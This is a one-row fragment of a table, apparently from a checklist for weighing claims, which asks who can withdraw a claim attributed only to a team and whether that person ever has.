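| It names a team but no person | Who can withdraw the claim, and has that person ever done so? |
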